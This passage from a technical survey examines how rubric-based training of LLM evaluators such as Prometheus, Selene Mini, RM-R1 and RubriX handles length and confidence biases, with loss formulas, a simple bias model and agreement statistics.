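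Kim and colleagues controlled the length of the five answers to be graded for each instruction. According to their appendices, they gave GPT-4 the number of sentences in the reference answer and instructed it to write the same number, with quality depending on the rubric and not on length. Their main text instead describes "a uniform length among the reference answers for each score". Taken literally, this makes little sense, because each instruction has only one reference answer and that answer is worth a 5.

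A plot in the appendix shows that most answers are near 200 tokens long, whatever their score. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are about 150 English words.) Kim and colleagues don't give the average length for each score, so the plot supports the claim that lengths are similar across scores, but not that they are equal.

The matching is loose in other ways. Two answers with the same number of sentences can differ a lot in word count, and GPT-4 does not always write as much as it is told to. The author's note in the table is 56 words long and has a score of 1. If many low-scoring answers were this short, the model could still learn that short answers are bad, although the plot suggests that most were longer.

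Rubrics about brevity pose a harder problem. GPT-4 had to make reference answers as detailed as possible, except when the rubric was about conciseness. The graded answers had to match the reference answer's sentence count even for these rubrics, so a rambling answer that should score 1 for brevity had as many sentences as the concise reference. GPT-4 could still make the sentences wordy, but the examples would rarely show the most obvious fault, which is going on too long.

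### The control for score frequency

The second control, meant to prevent decision bias, gives each score from 1 to 5 exactly 20,000 examples, with one answer at each score for every instruction. If most of the training answers had earned a 4 or a 5, the model could have done fairly well by ignoring the answer and guessing a high score.

Scores in existing data can be very unbalanced. Kim and colleagues trained a comparison model on answers from FLASK, a dataset with only 12 general rubrics, and found the scores heavily skewed towards 5. To even them out, they had to cut the training set from about 67,500 examples to 30,000.

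Training on every score equally often stops the model from doing better in training by favouring one score, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will give scores at sensible frequencies in use. A strong model's answers should receive many 5s, for example, and an evaluator trained this way may give too few.

### Confident wording and balance

Kim and colleagues don't describe any control for how confident the answers sound or whether they present several sides. They found that the sentiment of the rubrics' score descriptions becomes steadily more positive from score 1 to score 5, but they don't report a similar check on the answers.

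The author's note shows how tone could become a clue to the score. One of its five sentences is an admission that the note should be funny, "but I'm not sure how to do that." The phrase "I'm not sure" is also among the expressions of doubt that lowered judges' ratings of correct answers in the EMBER tests. Here the hedge deserves a low score because it doesn't help a writer who asks for jokes. But if GPT-4 often made bad answers sound unsure, whatever the rubric was about, hedging would go with low scores across hundreds of criteria, and a model trained on those scores could learn to mark it down everywhere.

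One example cannot show how common this is, but the dataset is public, so anyone could count expressions of doubt and certainty at each score, ideally excluding rubrics for which confidence is relevant.

How the model scores balanced answers depends largely on which rubrics the collection contains. A rubric for a fair account of both sides should train the model not to penalize balance, while one for a persuasive speech should train it to penalize balance. The model needs some of each to learn that the right treatment of balance depends on the rubric. Kim and colleagues report that their criteria overlap little in wording, but not how many concern balance or persuasion.

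### What the model learns to predict

Kim and colleagues started from Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, in sizes of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained it to continue each prompt with GPT-4's feedback, a fixed marker and the score. They do not print the loss, the quantity that training reduces, but they used Meta's standard training code and counted only the feedback and the score. The loss for one example is therefore

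L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the whole prompt, with its four inputs, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the feedback, the marker and the score. The term p_θ is the probability that the model, with its current weights θ, gives to the correct next token. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 1.4 if the probability is 0.25. The sum leaves out the tokens of the prompt, so the model isn't trained to write instructions or rubrics. Kim and colleagues found that including the instruction in the loss made the evaluator worse.

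The score is one digit after feedback that often runs to about a hundred words, so nearly all of the loss comes from the feedback. GPT-4's prompt required the feedback's last sentence to include "So the overall score is", followed by the number, and Prometheus reproduces this sentence in several published examples. The model therefore grades while it writes the feedback, and after the marker it only has to copy the number.

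This lets a reader check whether the feedback discusses the rubric or something else. But the loss rewards feedback that resembles GPT-4's, including any preferences GPT-4 has. It doesn't measure whether the stated reasons determined the score.

The loss also treats all wrong scores alike. If the right score is 4 and the model gives it a probability of 0.4, the penalty for that token is the same whether the remaining probability is on 5 or on 1.

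### Prometheus 2 and pairwise comparison

The first Prometheus learned only to score single answers. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise comparison by pairing the answers in the Feedback Collection. Each of the 20,000 instructions had five answers, which make ten possible pairs, so the new dataset, called the Preference Collection, had 200,000 pairs. The answer with the higher score in the original data counted as the better one, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback on what the two answers had in common and how they differed under the criterion.

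Each example still includes a rubric, but the rubric contains only the criterion, without descriptions of the five scores. For the photosynthesis question, the model would be told that a non-expert should be able to understand the answer, but nothing about jargon. It has to infer what makes one answer easier to understand than another, which leaves more room for its own preferences.

Kim and colleagues balanced the verdicts, with "A" and "B" each correct 100,000 times, so the model gains nothing by always choosing the first answer. They describe no new control for length or tone. The pairs come from the answers in the Feedback Collection, so the better answer should not usually be the longer one, to the extent that the original length matching worked. Any link between hedging and low scores in that dataset would also carry over.

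The team then trained two copies of the same base model, one on single answers and one on pairs, and combined their weights. In the simplest version,

θ_final = α θ_direct + (1 − α) θ_pairwise

where α sets the share of each copy. If a particular weight is 0.2 in one copy and 0.4 in the other, and α is 0.5, the merged model gets 0.3. The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly drops some of the changes that training made to each copy and enlarges the rest before combining them. The base models were Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B.

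Training one model on both kinds of data worked less well than merging two models, each trained on one kind. With Mistral-7B, the average correlation with GPT-4's scores for single answers was 0.54 after training on single answers alone, 0.49 after training on both kinds together, and just over 0.6 after merging. Merging two copies trained on the same kind of data did not produce this improvement, so the benefit does not come simply from averaging two models. Kim and colleagues guess that the two tasks are similar enough to combine but different enough to interfere in joint training, though they say a proper explanation is still missing.

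The evaluator handles only the two formats it was trained on. Its developers acknowledge that it was not built for a scale from 1 to 10 or for a checklist, both of which a general model can usually handle with a new prompt.

### Learning from good and bad judgments

Selene Mini, an open evaluator that Atla released in January 2025, learns from judgments it should avoid as well as judgments it should imitate, whereas Prometheus learns only from the second kind. Atla trained Selene Mini from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, including the Feedback Collection. Depending on the example, the model must give a score, pick the better of two answers, or assign a label such as "yes" or "no".

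For each example, the developers kept the correct verdict from the dataset and made up a wrong one. When the verdict was a choice between two answers, the wrong verdict was the other answer. When it was a score from 1 to 5, the wrong score was at least two points off, such as a 4 or a 5 when the right score was 2. A language model then wrote a critique supporting each verdict. In the example of the author's note, the good critique explains why the answer deserves a 1, and the bad one praises its "great job of incorporating humor" and gives it a 3.

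The training loss has two parts. In simplified form, it is

L = −log σ(β[Δ_good − Δ_bad]) − α log p_θ(good judgment | x)

Δ_good is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good judgment has become since the start of training, and Δ_bad is the same for the bad judgment. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the gap between Δ_good and Δ_bad counts. The first part of the loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. It falls as the gap widens, but the gap can widen even while both judgments become less likely. The second part, the same kind of loss that Prometheus uses, keeps the probability of the good judgment up. The judgments include critiques in 70% of the training pairs and are verdicts alone in the other 30%.

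The developers put the grading standard in the prompt, sometimes with a full rubric and a reference answer, as in the author's note. But a yes-or-no task has no descriptions of five scores, so much of the training may use simpler standards than those in the Feedback Collection.

*Atla Selene Mini* describes several quality checks but no balancing of answer length or tone. The developers shuffled the order of the answers in the pairwise data. They also checked each critique against its verdict and removed the 0.8% of good critiques that didn't match. For four of the largest datasets, they used a scalar reward model to drop low-scoring examples. This may have improved the data, but it also made the training data depend on that reward model's preferences.

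Training on pairs of good and bad judgments does not control for length either. Both judgments in a pair concern the same answer, so the model learns which verdict was right but not which features of the answer to ignore. If a dataset's preferred answers are mostly longer, the good judgments will mostly favour longer answers. Bias-aware training changes the answers themselves and gives the worse one the attractive but irrelevant feature, such as extra length.

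Some of Selene Mini's pairwise prompts include an instruction that length should not affect the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues (2026) gave the judges they tested a similar instruction, but the judges still marked down padded answers, so prompt instructions do not replace the need for balanced data.

### Judges that write or reason from a rubric

Writing a good rubric for every question takes work, and some newer judges write their own. But a poor rubric can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o write rubrics from the question alone and then use them to judge pairs of answers. Its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without rubrics to 42.9%. When GPT-4o could see sample answers while writing the rubrics, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. On a second benchmark, made of human preferences,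 even the rubrics written with sample answers lowered its accuracy slightly, from 67.1% to 64.7%.

RM-R1, a family of judges from 2025, learns to write its own rubrics. Its training data are pairs of answers with a label for the better one. The model first imitates reasoning by stronger models and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes judgments and earns a reward when the verdict matches the label. Roughly, this stage maximises

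E[R(verdict, label)] − β KL(p_θ, p_ref)

The first term is the average reward, and the second penalizes the model for changing too much from how it was before this stage. For a chat question, RM-R1 writes a rubric and judges both answers by it. For a reasoning problem, it first works out its own solution.

Rubric-RM, from the OpenRubrics project (also 2025), uses one model to write the rubric and another to judge by it. A language model generates the training rubrics by comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one and listing criteria that would explain the preference. The developers keep a rubric only if judging by it reproduces the known preference. Both models then learn by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

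R3 (2025) is closer to Prometheus. It takes the rubric as an input and is trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, although a language model wrote the rubrics for training data that lacked them. It can score one answer, compare two, or give a yes-or-no verdict.

None of these training signals has a separate term for length or confidence, so any protection against these biases has to come from the choice of data. If people preferred the longer answer in most of the pairs, RM-R1 would earn rewards for choosing long answers, whatever rubric it wrote first. In the OpenRubrics method, a model that compares a long preferred answer with a short rejected one could list "covers the topic in depth" as a criterion, and the rubric would pass the filter because it reproduces the preference. A supplied rubric at least comes from outside the pair being judged, whereas a rubric derived from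 preferences can turn their bias into a written rule. The judge can then follow its rubric faithfully and still favour length.

### RubriX and direct matching of score descriptions

RubriX (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) compares an answer directly with each score description and returns a probability for every score, much as the typed decision models do for their allowed answers. It writes no text, whereas the evaluators above write some before or along with a verdict.

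RubriX uses the language model Qwen3-8B as an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. It encodes the conversation, the answer and the criterion together, and each score description separately. Two small networks then convert the results into lists of 512 numbers that can be compared. The score for description k is

s_k = 100 × cos(answer, description k)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, then gives

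p_k = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The factor of 100 amplifies small differences in the cosine. If the cosine is 0.62 for the description of a 4 and 0.60 for the description of a 3, RubriX assigns the 4 about seven times the probability of the 3.

Its loss also deals with the weakness noted in Prometheus, that all wrong scores cost the same. One part is the usual −log p_y, where y is the right score. The other is the ranked probability score, which adds up the probabilities from the lowest score upwards and compares the running totals with the correct ones:

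RPS = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ (P_k − 1[y ≤ k])²

The sum runs over every score except the highest. K is the number of possible scores, P_k is the probability that RubriX assigns to score k or lower, and the bracketed 1 equals 1 if the right score is k or lower and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right score is 4 and RubriX assigns a probability of 0.4 to 4 and 0.1 to 5. If it assigns the remaining 0.5 to 3, the ranked probability score is 0.065. If it assigns the 0.5 to 1 instead, the ranked probability score is 0.19, while −log p_y is 0.92 in both cases. Paramasivam and Rajkumar adjust the weight of the second part during training so that the two parts contribute about equally.

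RubriX is always given the rubric and, unlike Prometheus, uses the rubric's descriptions themselves as the possible verdicts. But it encodes each description separately from the answer, so it can only compare the two encodings. Prometheus processes the rubric and the answer together, so it can check a phrase such as "only a few complex terms" against particular words in the answer. RubriX also gives no feedback to show what a high probability was based on.

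The training set has 34,261 examples, of which 22,450 (about two-thirds) come from the Feedback Collection. Most of the others come from public data with human ratings or preferences and from a private dataset of 8,039 examples generated by a language model. Paramasivam and Rajkumar took at most 25 examples per criterion from the public data and balanced the scores within each criterion, which guards against decision bias.

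They also checked the labels in their private data more strictly than Kim and colleagues appear to have done for the Feedback Collection. A second grader scored each answer without knowing the intended score, and the example stayed in the set only if the two scores matched exactly. This removes answers that didn't match their intended score, though it may also remove borderline cases. If the second grader preferred long or confident answers, the filter would tend to keep examples that fit that preference.

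Paramasivam and Rajkumar do not mention balancing RubriX's training data for length or tone. Two-thirds of the examples come from the Feedback Collection, so they retain its rough length matching and any link between hedging and low scores. The public ratings include verbosity, one of the few criteria directly about length, but the researchers reserved that criterion for testing.

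## Why rubric training should reduce the biases, and where the argument can fail

The argument for rubric training has four premises:

1. A judge without a rubric has to guess what matters in an answer, and when it can't tell which answer is better, it falls back on cues such as length.
2. A rubric names what matters.
3. Training on many rubrics teaches a judge to use whichever one it receives.
4. Balanced training data removes the reward for following a cue.

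Kim and colleagues say that without a rubric an evaluator must already know which details matter, and they built Prometheus's training data with many rubrics and matched answer lengths. They do not claim that a rubric by itself makes a judge less sensitive to length or tone. That is an inference, though *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) makes the claim for confident tone. It advises developers to ask which answer better meets named criteria, rather than just which is better, because scoring separate components "reduces the impact of confident but incorrect answers". For length it recommends other remedies, such as cutting the longer answer until it is at most 20% longer than the shorter one.

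### What a judge does when it cannot tell

Results from close calls give some support to the idea that judges fall back on cues. *AudioJudge* (2025) had models that process speech compare spoken chatbot answers. When people had rated a pair as a tie, every model tended to prefer the longer answer. The ranking of whole systems hardly changed, which the paper attributes partly to ties making up only about 20% of the pairs.

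A rubric may not help with every close call, however. It can list accuracy as a criterion for a medical answer, but it doesn't supply the medical knowledge needed to judge accuracy. A reference answer may do more in such cases. Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus, removing one input at a time, and tested it on new rubrics. Its correlation with the intended scores fell from 0.847 to 0.745 without the rubric and to 0.626 without the reference answer. These figures measure agreement, not bias, but they suggest that an evaluator often needs a reference answer as well as a rubric.

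Naming a criterion also helps more when the criterion is easy to see in the text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a group of judges scored chatbot answers on several criteria from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers. Every judge agreed best with the labels on verbosity, the amount of detail in an answer, which is easier to see than accuracy or insight. A judge can therefore estimate an answer's length reliably even when it can't do the same for quality, and training can teach it to rely on length.

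### A small model of training

A simplified judge shows when that happens. Suppose its score is

score = aq + bl + ch

Here q is the judge's noisy estimate of how well the answer meets the rubric, l is the answer's length in hundreds of words above or below the average, and h is how confident the wording sounds compared with the average. The weights a, b and c determine how much q, l and h count toward the score. If b is 0.5, an extra 100 words add half a point even when q stays the same, so b is the judge's length bias.

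Training compares the score with the correct label, y, also measured from its average. If the loss is half the average squared error, its gradient on b is

E[(score − y) × l]

where E is the average over the training examples. Each training step moves b in the opposite direction to the gradient. The result depends on how length varies in the data.

Suppose first that better answers tend to be longer. A judge that read quality perfectly would have no use for length. But q is noisy, so length gives extra information about the label, and the loss is lowest when b is positive. If confidence is left out and y and l are scaled to have a variance of 1, the best value is

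b = rn / (1 + n − r²)

where r is the correlation between length and the label, and n is the variance of the noise in q. With r at 0.3 and n at 1, b is about 0.16. If a rubric makes quality easier to read and lowers n to 0.25, b falls to about 0.06. So in this model a rubric can reduce length bias even when the data are unbalanced, but it can't remove the bias unless the judge reads quality perfectly.

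Now suppose length is unrelated to the label, with short and long answers at every score. If length is also unrelated to q and h, the gradient reduces to b × E[l²], and every step shrinks b by the same fraction. If each step removes 10%, a b of 0.5 falls to about 0.06 after 20 steps. If padding also inflates the judge's reading of quality, training pushes b below zero to cancel the effect.

The last possibility is that every training answer has the same length. Then l is always zero, so the gradient on b is also zero and b keeps its value from before training. If b is 0.5 points per 100 words, 200 words of padding would still add one point, turning a 3 into a 4. A test set with equally uniform lengths would not reveal the problem, because b has no effect on its scores either.

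*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves a more general version of this result. It studies a linear model with two layers, one that extracts features from the input and one that turns them into a prediction. Under squared loss, fine-tuning leaves the extracted features unchanged in any direction the training data don't cover. The second layer can still change, so in a two-layer judge the effect of length could rise or fall, but training on these data would not consistently move it towards zero.

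Prometheus is not linear, and it learns by predicting the words of GPT-4's feedback rather than by minimising squared error. The linear model can therefore suggest which habits the training data reinforce, but it can't predict how large a real evaluator's bias will be.

### What happened when researchers balanced the data

The evidence on balancing comes mostly from scalar reward models, which have no rubric. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes their length bias to spurious correlations in the training data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that such a model can score well on pairs where the longer answer is preferred just by favoring length.

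*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested balancing on three datasets of preferences between answers. The researchers grouped the pairs by difference in answer length, in 10-token bins, and dropped pairs from each bin until the longer answer was preferred in half of them. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs and measured how closely the rewards followed length.

| Dataset | Share of pairs in which the longer answer won, before balancing | Correlation of reward with length, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
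|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

WebGPT's data had the weakest preference for long answers, but its reward model followed length most closely. A possible explanation from the small model is that when quality is very hard to assess, the judge gives q almost no weight, so its score follows length closely even if length predicts the label poorly. WebGPT's reward model was also the least accurate of the three, which is consistent with this explanation. After balancing, its accuracy was little better than chance, so removing the length cue did not make it better at assessing quality.

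Balancing nearly removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, as the model predicts, but hardly changed it on RLCD. To find out why, the researchers tracked how confident reward models were about each training pair. Confidence was low for most pairs, and the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. The paper suggests that the models rely too much on a small set of easy examples in which the longer answer wins. Making longer and shorter answers win equally often may not be enough if the easiest pairs still favour long answers.

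*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines length-balanced sampling with a length penalty in the reward model's loss.

### What length matching did for Prometheus

Kim and colleagues matched lengths only among the five answers to each instruction, so length still varies between instructions. To the extent that the matching worked, this variation is unrelated to the score. In the small model, the variation shrinks b, but slowly, because most answers have similar lengths. If the standard deviation of length were 30 words, b would shrink about 11 times more slowly than if it were 100.

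A real evaluator could also respond to an answer's length relative to the reference answer in its prompt. The matching kept relative length nearly constant, so the training data contained little to correct a preference for answers longer than the reference. Training on this data probably left much of the old length bias in place without adding a strong new one. This is an inference from how the dataset was built. Kim and colleagues found that neither Prometheus nor GPT-4 tended to give higher scores to longer answers in their tests, but they note that the tests contained no answers designed to expose length bias.

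The old bias would come from the base model. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, suggest that a model trained to write fluent, verbose text also prefers such text when judging. Zhou and colleagues likewise trace preferences for style and structure to pretraining. Neither group tested the idea directly. If it is right, the choice of base model matters a great deal. An evaluator built on one of the 2026 models that penalize padding could still penalize it after training on length-matched data.

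A more reliable fix would be to include a short and a padded version of each answer and give both the same label, so that relative length varies at every score. Bias-aware training goes further and pads the worse answer. In the small model, training only on such pairs would push b below zero and penalize length, so the data would also need good answers that are long.

### The same reasoning applied to confidence

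The weight on confidence, c, behaves the same way. It probably starts above zero, because most judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* marked correct answers down for hedging even when they could see a reference answer. A straight line fits poorly here. Emphatic wording did not earn higher verdicts than plain wording, so the penalty for hedging is the effect that matters.

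The Feedback Collection did not control for tone, so the effect of training on the evaluator's penalty for hedging depends on how GPT-4 wrote the answers. If it wrote nearly all of them in the same assured voice, the amount of hedging hardly varied, and the evaluator would keep its base model's penalty. A judge that used to take half a point off for "I'm not sure, but" would still do so after 100,000 examples. If GPT-4 hedged more in its bad answers, training would have strengthened the penalty. Training would have reduced it only if hedged and assured answers were spread evenly across the scores. The way the data was built did not ensure this, so the case for expecting less bias is weaker for confidence than for length.

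### Rubrics that reward length or commitment

Even a judge that learns to follow rubrics will favour long answers if the rubric does. If a rubric describes a 5 as "comprehensive", an answer with more relevant content should score higher, and this is not a bias. But the judge has to work out whether the extra words add content, and when it can't, it can easily use length instead, as may have happened under Soumik's generic rubric.

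A criterion such as "takes a clear position" does the same for decisiveness. In the rent cap example, a judge that gave the short, balanced reply a 2 would be following its instructions. If the user wanted a fair account, the rubric is at fault, and training the judge better would only make it apply the wrong standard more consistently.

More specific wording can help. "Explains the effect on current tenants, future tenants and owners" gives the judge three things to look for, and a response earns no extra credit for repeating one of them. To meet the criterion "Says what the choice depends on", a response has to reach a conclusion but doesn't have to take a side. But it is hard to know in advance whether a rubric will work as intended. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a framework for grading with rubrics, says that checking whether criteria measure what they are supposed to measure is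 an open problem. It also acknowledges that the framework does not explicitly address verbosity bias.

### Answers written to order

In most grading data, one person writes an answer and another scores it, but in the Feedback Collection, GPT-4 wrote each answer to fit a score. The data therefore reflects GPT-4's idea of what an answer at each score looks like. If GPT-4 hedges more when it writes low-scoring answers, the data would teach the evaluator to penalize hedging even under rubrics about other things. Matching answer lengths across scores would not prevent this.

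The evidence that language models associate hedging with weakness in this way is only indirect. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models graded answers to job interview questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 1 to a candidate who, when asked about handling feedback from teammates, replied, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow." The larger Llama-3.3-70B gave a 2 to a similar reply about resolving conflicts. The paper suggests that the models took "I try to" as a lack of confidence or competence. But both replies are a single sentence, and the models' stated objections were that they lacked detail or were too general, so brevity could explain the low scores. The paper also tested how Llama models grade answers, whereas the concern here is how GPT-4 writes them.

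Similarly, if GPT-4 tends to make weak answers to policy questions sound undecided, the evaluator could learn to treat weighing two sides as a sign of poor work. No source here tests this.

### Judges that ignore the rubric

Some evidence suggests that training on many rubrics teaches a judge to use them. Kim and colleagues compared Prometheus with a model of the same size trained on 12 general rubrics. On new rubrics, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.860 with the intended scores, against 0.454 for the comparison model. But the two models also learned from different questions and answers, and the test came from the same process as Prometheus's training data. On a test drawn from the comparison model's dataset, the comparison model did better, with a correlation of 0.517 against 0.467 for Prometheus.

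The design of the Feedback Collection also lets the evaluator do well without reading the rubric closely. Each instruction appears with only one rubric, and GPT-4 wrote the instruction to suit it. A request for a funny author's note already implies that humour matters, and the reference answer shows what good humour looks like. When Kim and colleagues trained the smaller Prometheus without rubrics, its correlation on the criteria used in training fell only from 0.860 to 0.837. The larger drop on new rubrics, to 0.745, indicates that the rubric helps when the criterion is unfamiliar.

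Huang and colleagues tested how well Prometheus spots false or toxic text and found it no more accurate with a prompt written for that purpose than with its original prompt. They conclude that it had lost the ability to follow such instructions. But its accuracy on false text was close to 50% with either prompt, so it may have interpreted the criterion correctly but lacked the knowledge to apply it.

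An evaluator that ignores its rubric gives balance the same weight every time, and no single weight suits both a rubric for a fair account and one for a debate speech. If the training data paired the same answer with both rubrics and labeled it differently under each, the evaluator would have to use the rubric to score the answer correctly.

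## What agreement with human and GPT-4 scores shows

Researchers first recommended rubric-trained evaluators because their scores resembled those of people and GPT-4. In a small test, Prometheus matched human scores about as well as GPT-4 did, but the match was much weaker in larger tests. Agreement is also a poor test for bias, because a judge can agree closely with people when it shares their preferences or when the test answers don't reveal its own.

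### The first comparison with human scores

Kim and colleagues had nine crowdworkers score answers to 45 questions, drawn from three test sets and each with its own rubric. Scores from Prometheus 13B had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with the human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With only 45 items, the 95% confidence interval for 0.897 is about 0.82 to 0.94, so the lead over GPT-4 could be chance. The lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is too large to be chance.

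The choice of items helped Prometheus. Some came from Feedback Bench, an in-house test set that Kim and colleagues made in the same way as the training data. They also left out maths and coding, where they admit GPT-4 is hard to beat. One of their published examples suggests how much leaving out coding matters. A C++ program was supposed to count how often one word appears in a file, but it overwrote that word and so counted every word. GPT-4 found the mistake and gave the program a 3, but Prometheus gave it a 5 and wrote feedback praising it as correct.

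The crowdworkers also compared the judges' written feedback, preferring Prometheus's to GPT-4's about 59% of the time and to GPT-3.5-Turbo's about 80% of the time. When they rejected feedback, they chose from six reasons. They most often rejected GPT-4's feedback for being too general or abstract, and Prometheus's for being too critical. Kim and colleagues suspect that training a model only to evaluate makes its feedback more critical.

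The 0.897 correlation between Prometheus's scores and the human scores doesn't rule out systematic harshness. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, regardless of their level, so it would stay the same if Prometheus took one point off every answer.

Annotators may also have preferred Prometheus's feedback partly because of its firm tone. In one example, a man faces a pole just after sunrise and the pole's shadow falls to his right, so he is facing south. ChatGPT had answered first west and then east. GPT-4's feedback gave the right direction and a score of 3. Prometheus wrongly stated that the man was facing west, called the answer inaccurate and gave it a 1. The annotators found GPT-4's feedback too abstract. A 1 may be the fairer score for an answer that contradicts itself, but the reason Prometheus gave for it was false. One example can't show that annotators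 generally prefer firm criticism, but it does show that people can approve of feedback that is wrong.

### Agreement with GPT-4 on familiar and unfamiliar tests

Kim and colleagues also measured agreement with GPT-4's scores, which are cheaper to collect than human scores. They used Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat prompts, as well as MT-Bench and FLASK. In the table, the Feedback Bench column gives the correlation with the scores that GPT-4's answers were written to earn. The other columns give the correlation with scores that GPT-4 assigned to other models' answers.

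| Judge | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, without further training | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Same model trained on 12 general rubrics | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4, scoring again | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

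On Feedback Bench, Prometheus beats GPT-4 itself, as expected of a model trained on 100,000 examples of the same kind. On the outside benchmarks, its correlation with GPT-4's scores falls below 0.5, so its scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in GPT-4's. Randomness in GPT-4's grading can't explain the gap, since GPT-4's scores correlate far better with each other when it grades the same responses again. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the instructions in the training data are long and detailed, while many in the outside benchmarks are short.

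These figures are hard to square with the human comparison. If two judges have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the same human scores, their correlation with each other must be at least

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Given their correlations of 0.897 and 0.882 with human scores, Prometheus and GPT-4 must have correlated with each other at 0.58 or higher on the 45 items. That is more than they usually agree on outside material, since their correlation across the whole of Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench was only about 0.47. The most likely reasons are that the 45 items included in-house ones and left out maths and coding questions.

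Kim and colleagues trained the model in the second row of the table to test whether training on many rubrics matters. They used FLASK, which has just 12 rubrics, because each instruction in the Feedback Collection suited only its own rubric. The comparison with Prometheus is fairest on Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, since neither model was trained on answers from them. Prometheus leads by 0.16 on Vicuna Bench and by 0.06 on MT-Bench, where the model trained on FLASK achieved most of the improvement over the untrained model. Prometheus also had more than three times as many training examples, so the number of rubrics may not explain its whole lead.

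Human preferences support the many-rubric approach more clearly. HHH Alignment is a set of 221 answer pairs in which people chose the more helpful, honest or harmless answer. Llama-2-Chat 13B picked the same answer as people in 73.8% of the pairs. Training on 12 rubrics lowered this to 67.4%, while Prometheus reached 79.2% and GPT-4 88.7%. The judges had no reference answers here. The four judges ranked in the same order on human verdicts from MT-Bench.

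### What the rubric and the reference answer contribute

When Kim and colleagues retrained the smaller Prometheus, leaving out one part at a time, they also covered Vicuna Bench and the written feedback.

| Version of Prometheus 7B | Feedback Bench, rubrics seen in training | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
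| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |
| Without written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |

Removing the rubric lowers agreement by about 0.10 on both Vicuna Bench and the new in-house rubrics. This is the original study's best evidence that the rubric itself helps outside the in-house tests. Changing the base model has a smaller but not negligible effect. Agreement on Vicuna Bench ranged from 0.404 to 0.470 across versions built on four Llama-based models, all with the rubric.

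Removing the reference answer lowers agreement by about 0.22 on new rubrics but only 0.11 on Vicuna Bench. The way GPT-4 wrote the in-house answers may explain the difference. It was given the reference answer each time it wrote a worse one, so comparing the two texts probably reveals a lot about the intended score. The answers in Vicuna Bench come from other models that had no such reference.

None of these versions was tested on padded answers, so the ablation doesn't measure how the rubric affects length bias. Without a rubric, the evaluator may have relied more on length or graded for the wrong quality, and either would lower the correlation.

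### Prometheus 2

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues used a much larger set of human scores, covering 2,000 answers to 200 FLASK prompts. The original Prometheus 13B had a correlation of 0.449 with these scores, half its correlation on the 45-item test. The larger test uses more general rubrics and answers from different models, so the two results are not directly comparable, but it is a better guide to ordinary use.

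| Judge | Correlation with human scores on FLASK |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, base of the original Prometheus | 0.263 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.449 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, base of the larger Prometheus 2 | 0.420 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.545 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.555 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 |

Prometheus 2 closes nearly half the gap between its predecessor and GPT-4. Some of that progress came from the base model, since Mixtral without evaluator training does almost as well as the original Prometheus. Evaluator training adds another 0.135.

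The benefit of training is less even when the judge chooses between two answers. On Auto-J's test set, it raised Mixtral's agreement with people from 73.5% to 80.0%, and on HHH Alignment from 77.4% to 85.5%. On MT-Bench the gain was half a point, from 71.4% to 72.0%, while GPT-4 reached 79.9%. (The Auto-J and MT-Bench figures exclude ties.)

The reference answer is important again. In a separate run on FLASK, Kim and colleagues tested the judges with and without it. The larger Prometheus 2's correlation with human scores was 0.169 higher than Mixtral's with a reference answer, but only 0.034 higher without one. Mixtral hardly used the reference. Kim and colleagues conclude that training teaches an evaluator to base its judgment on the reference answer. This skill is useful, but it differs from following a rubric. An evaluator that relies on the reference could even acquire a new preference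 for answers of about the same length.

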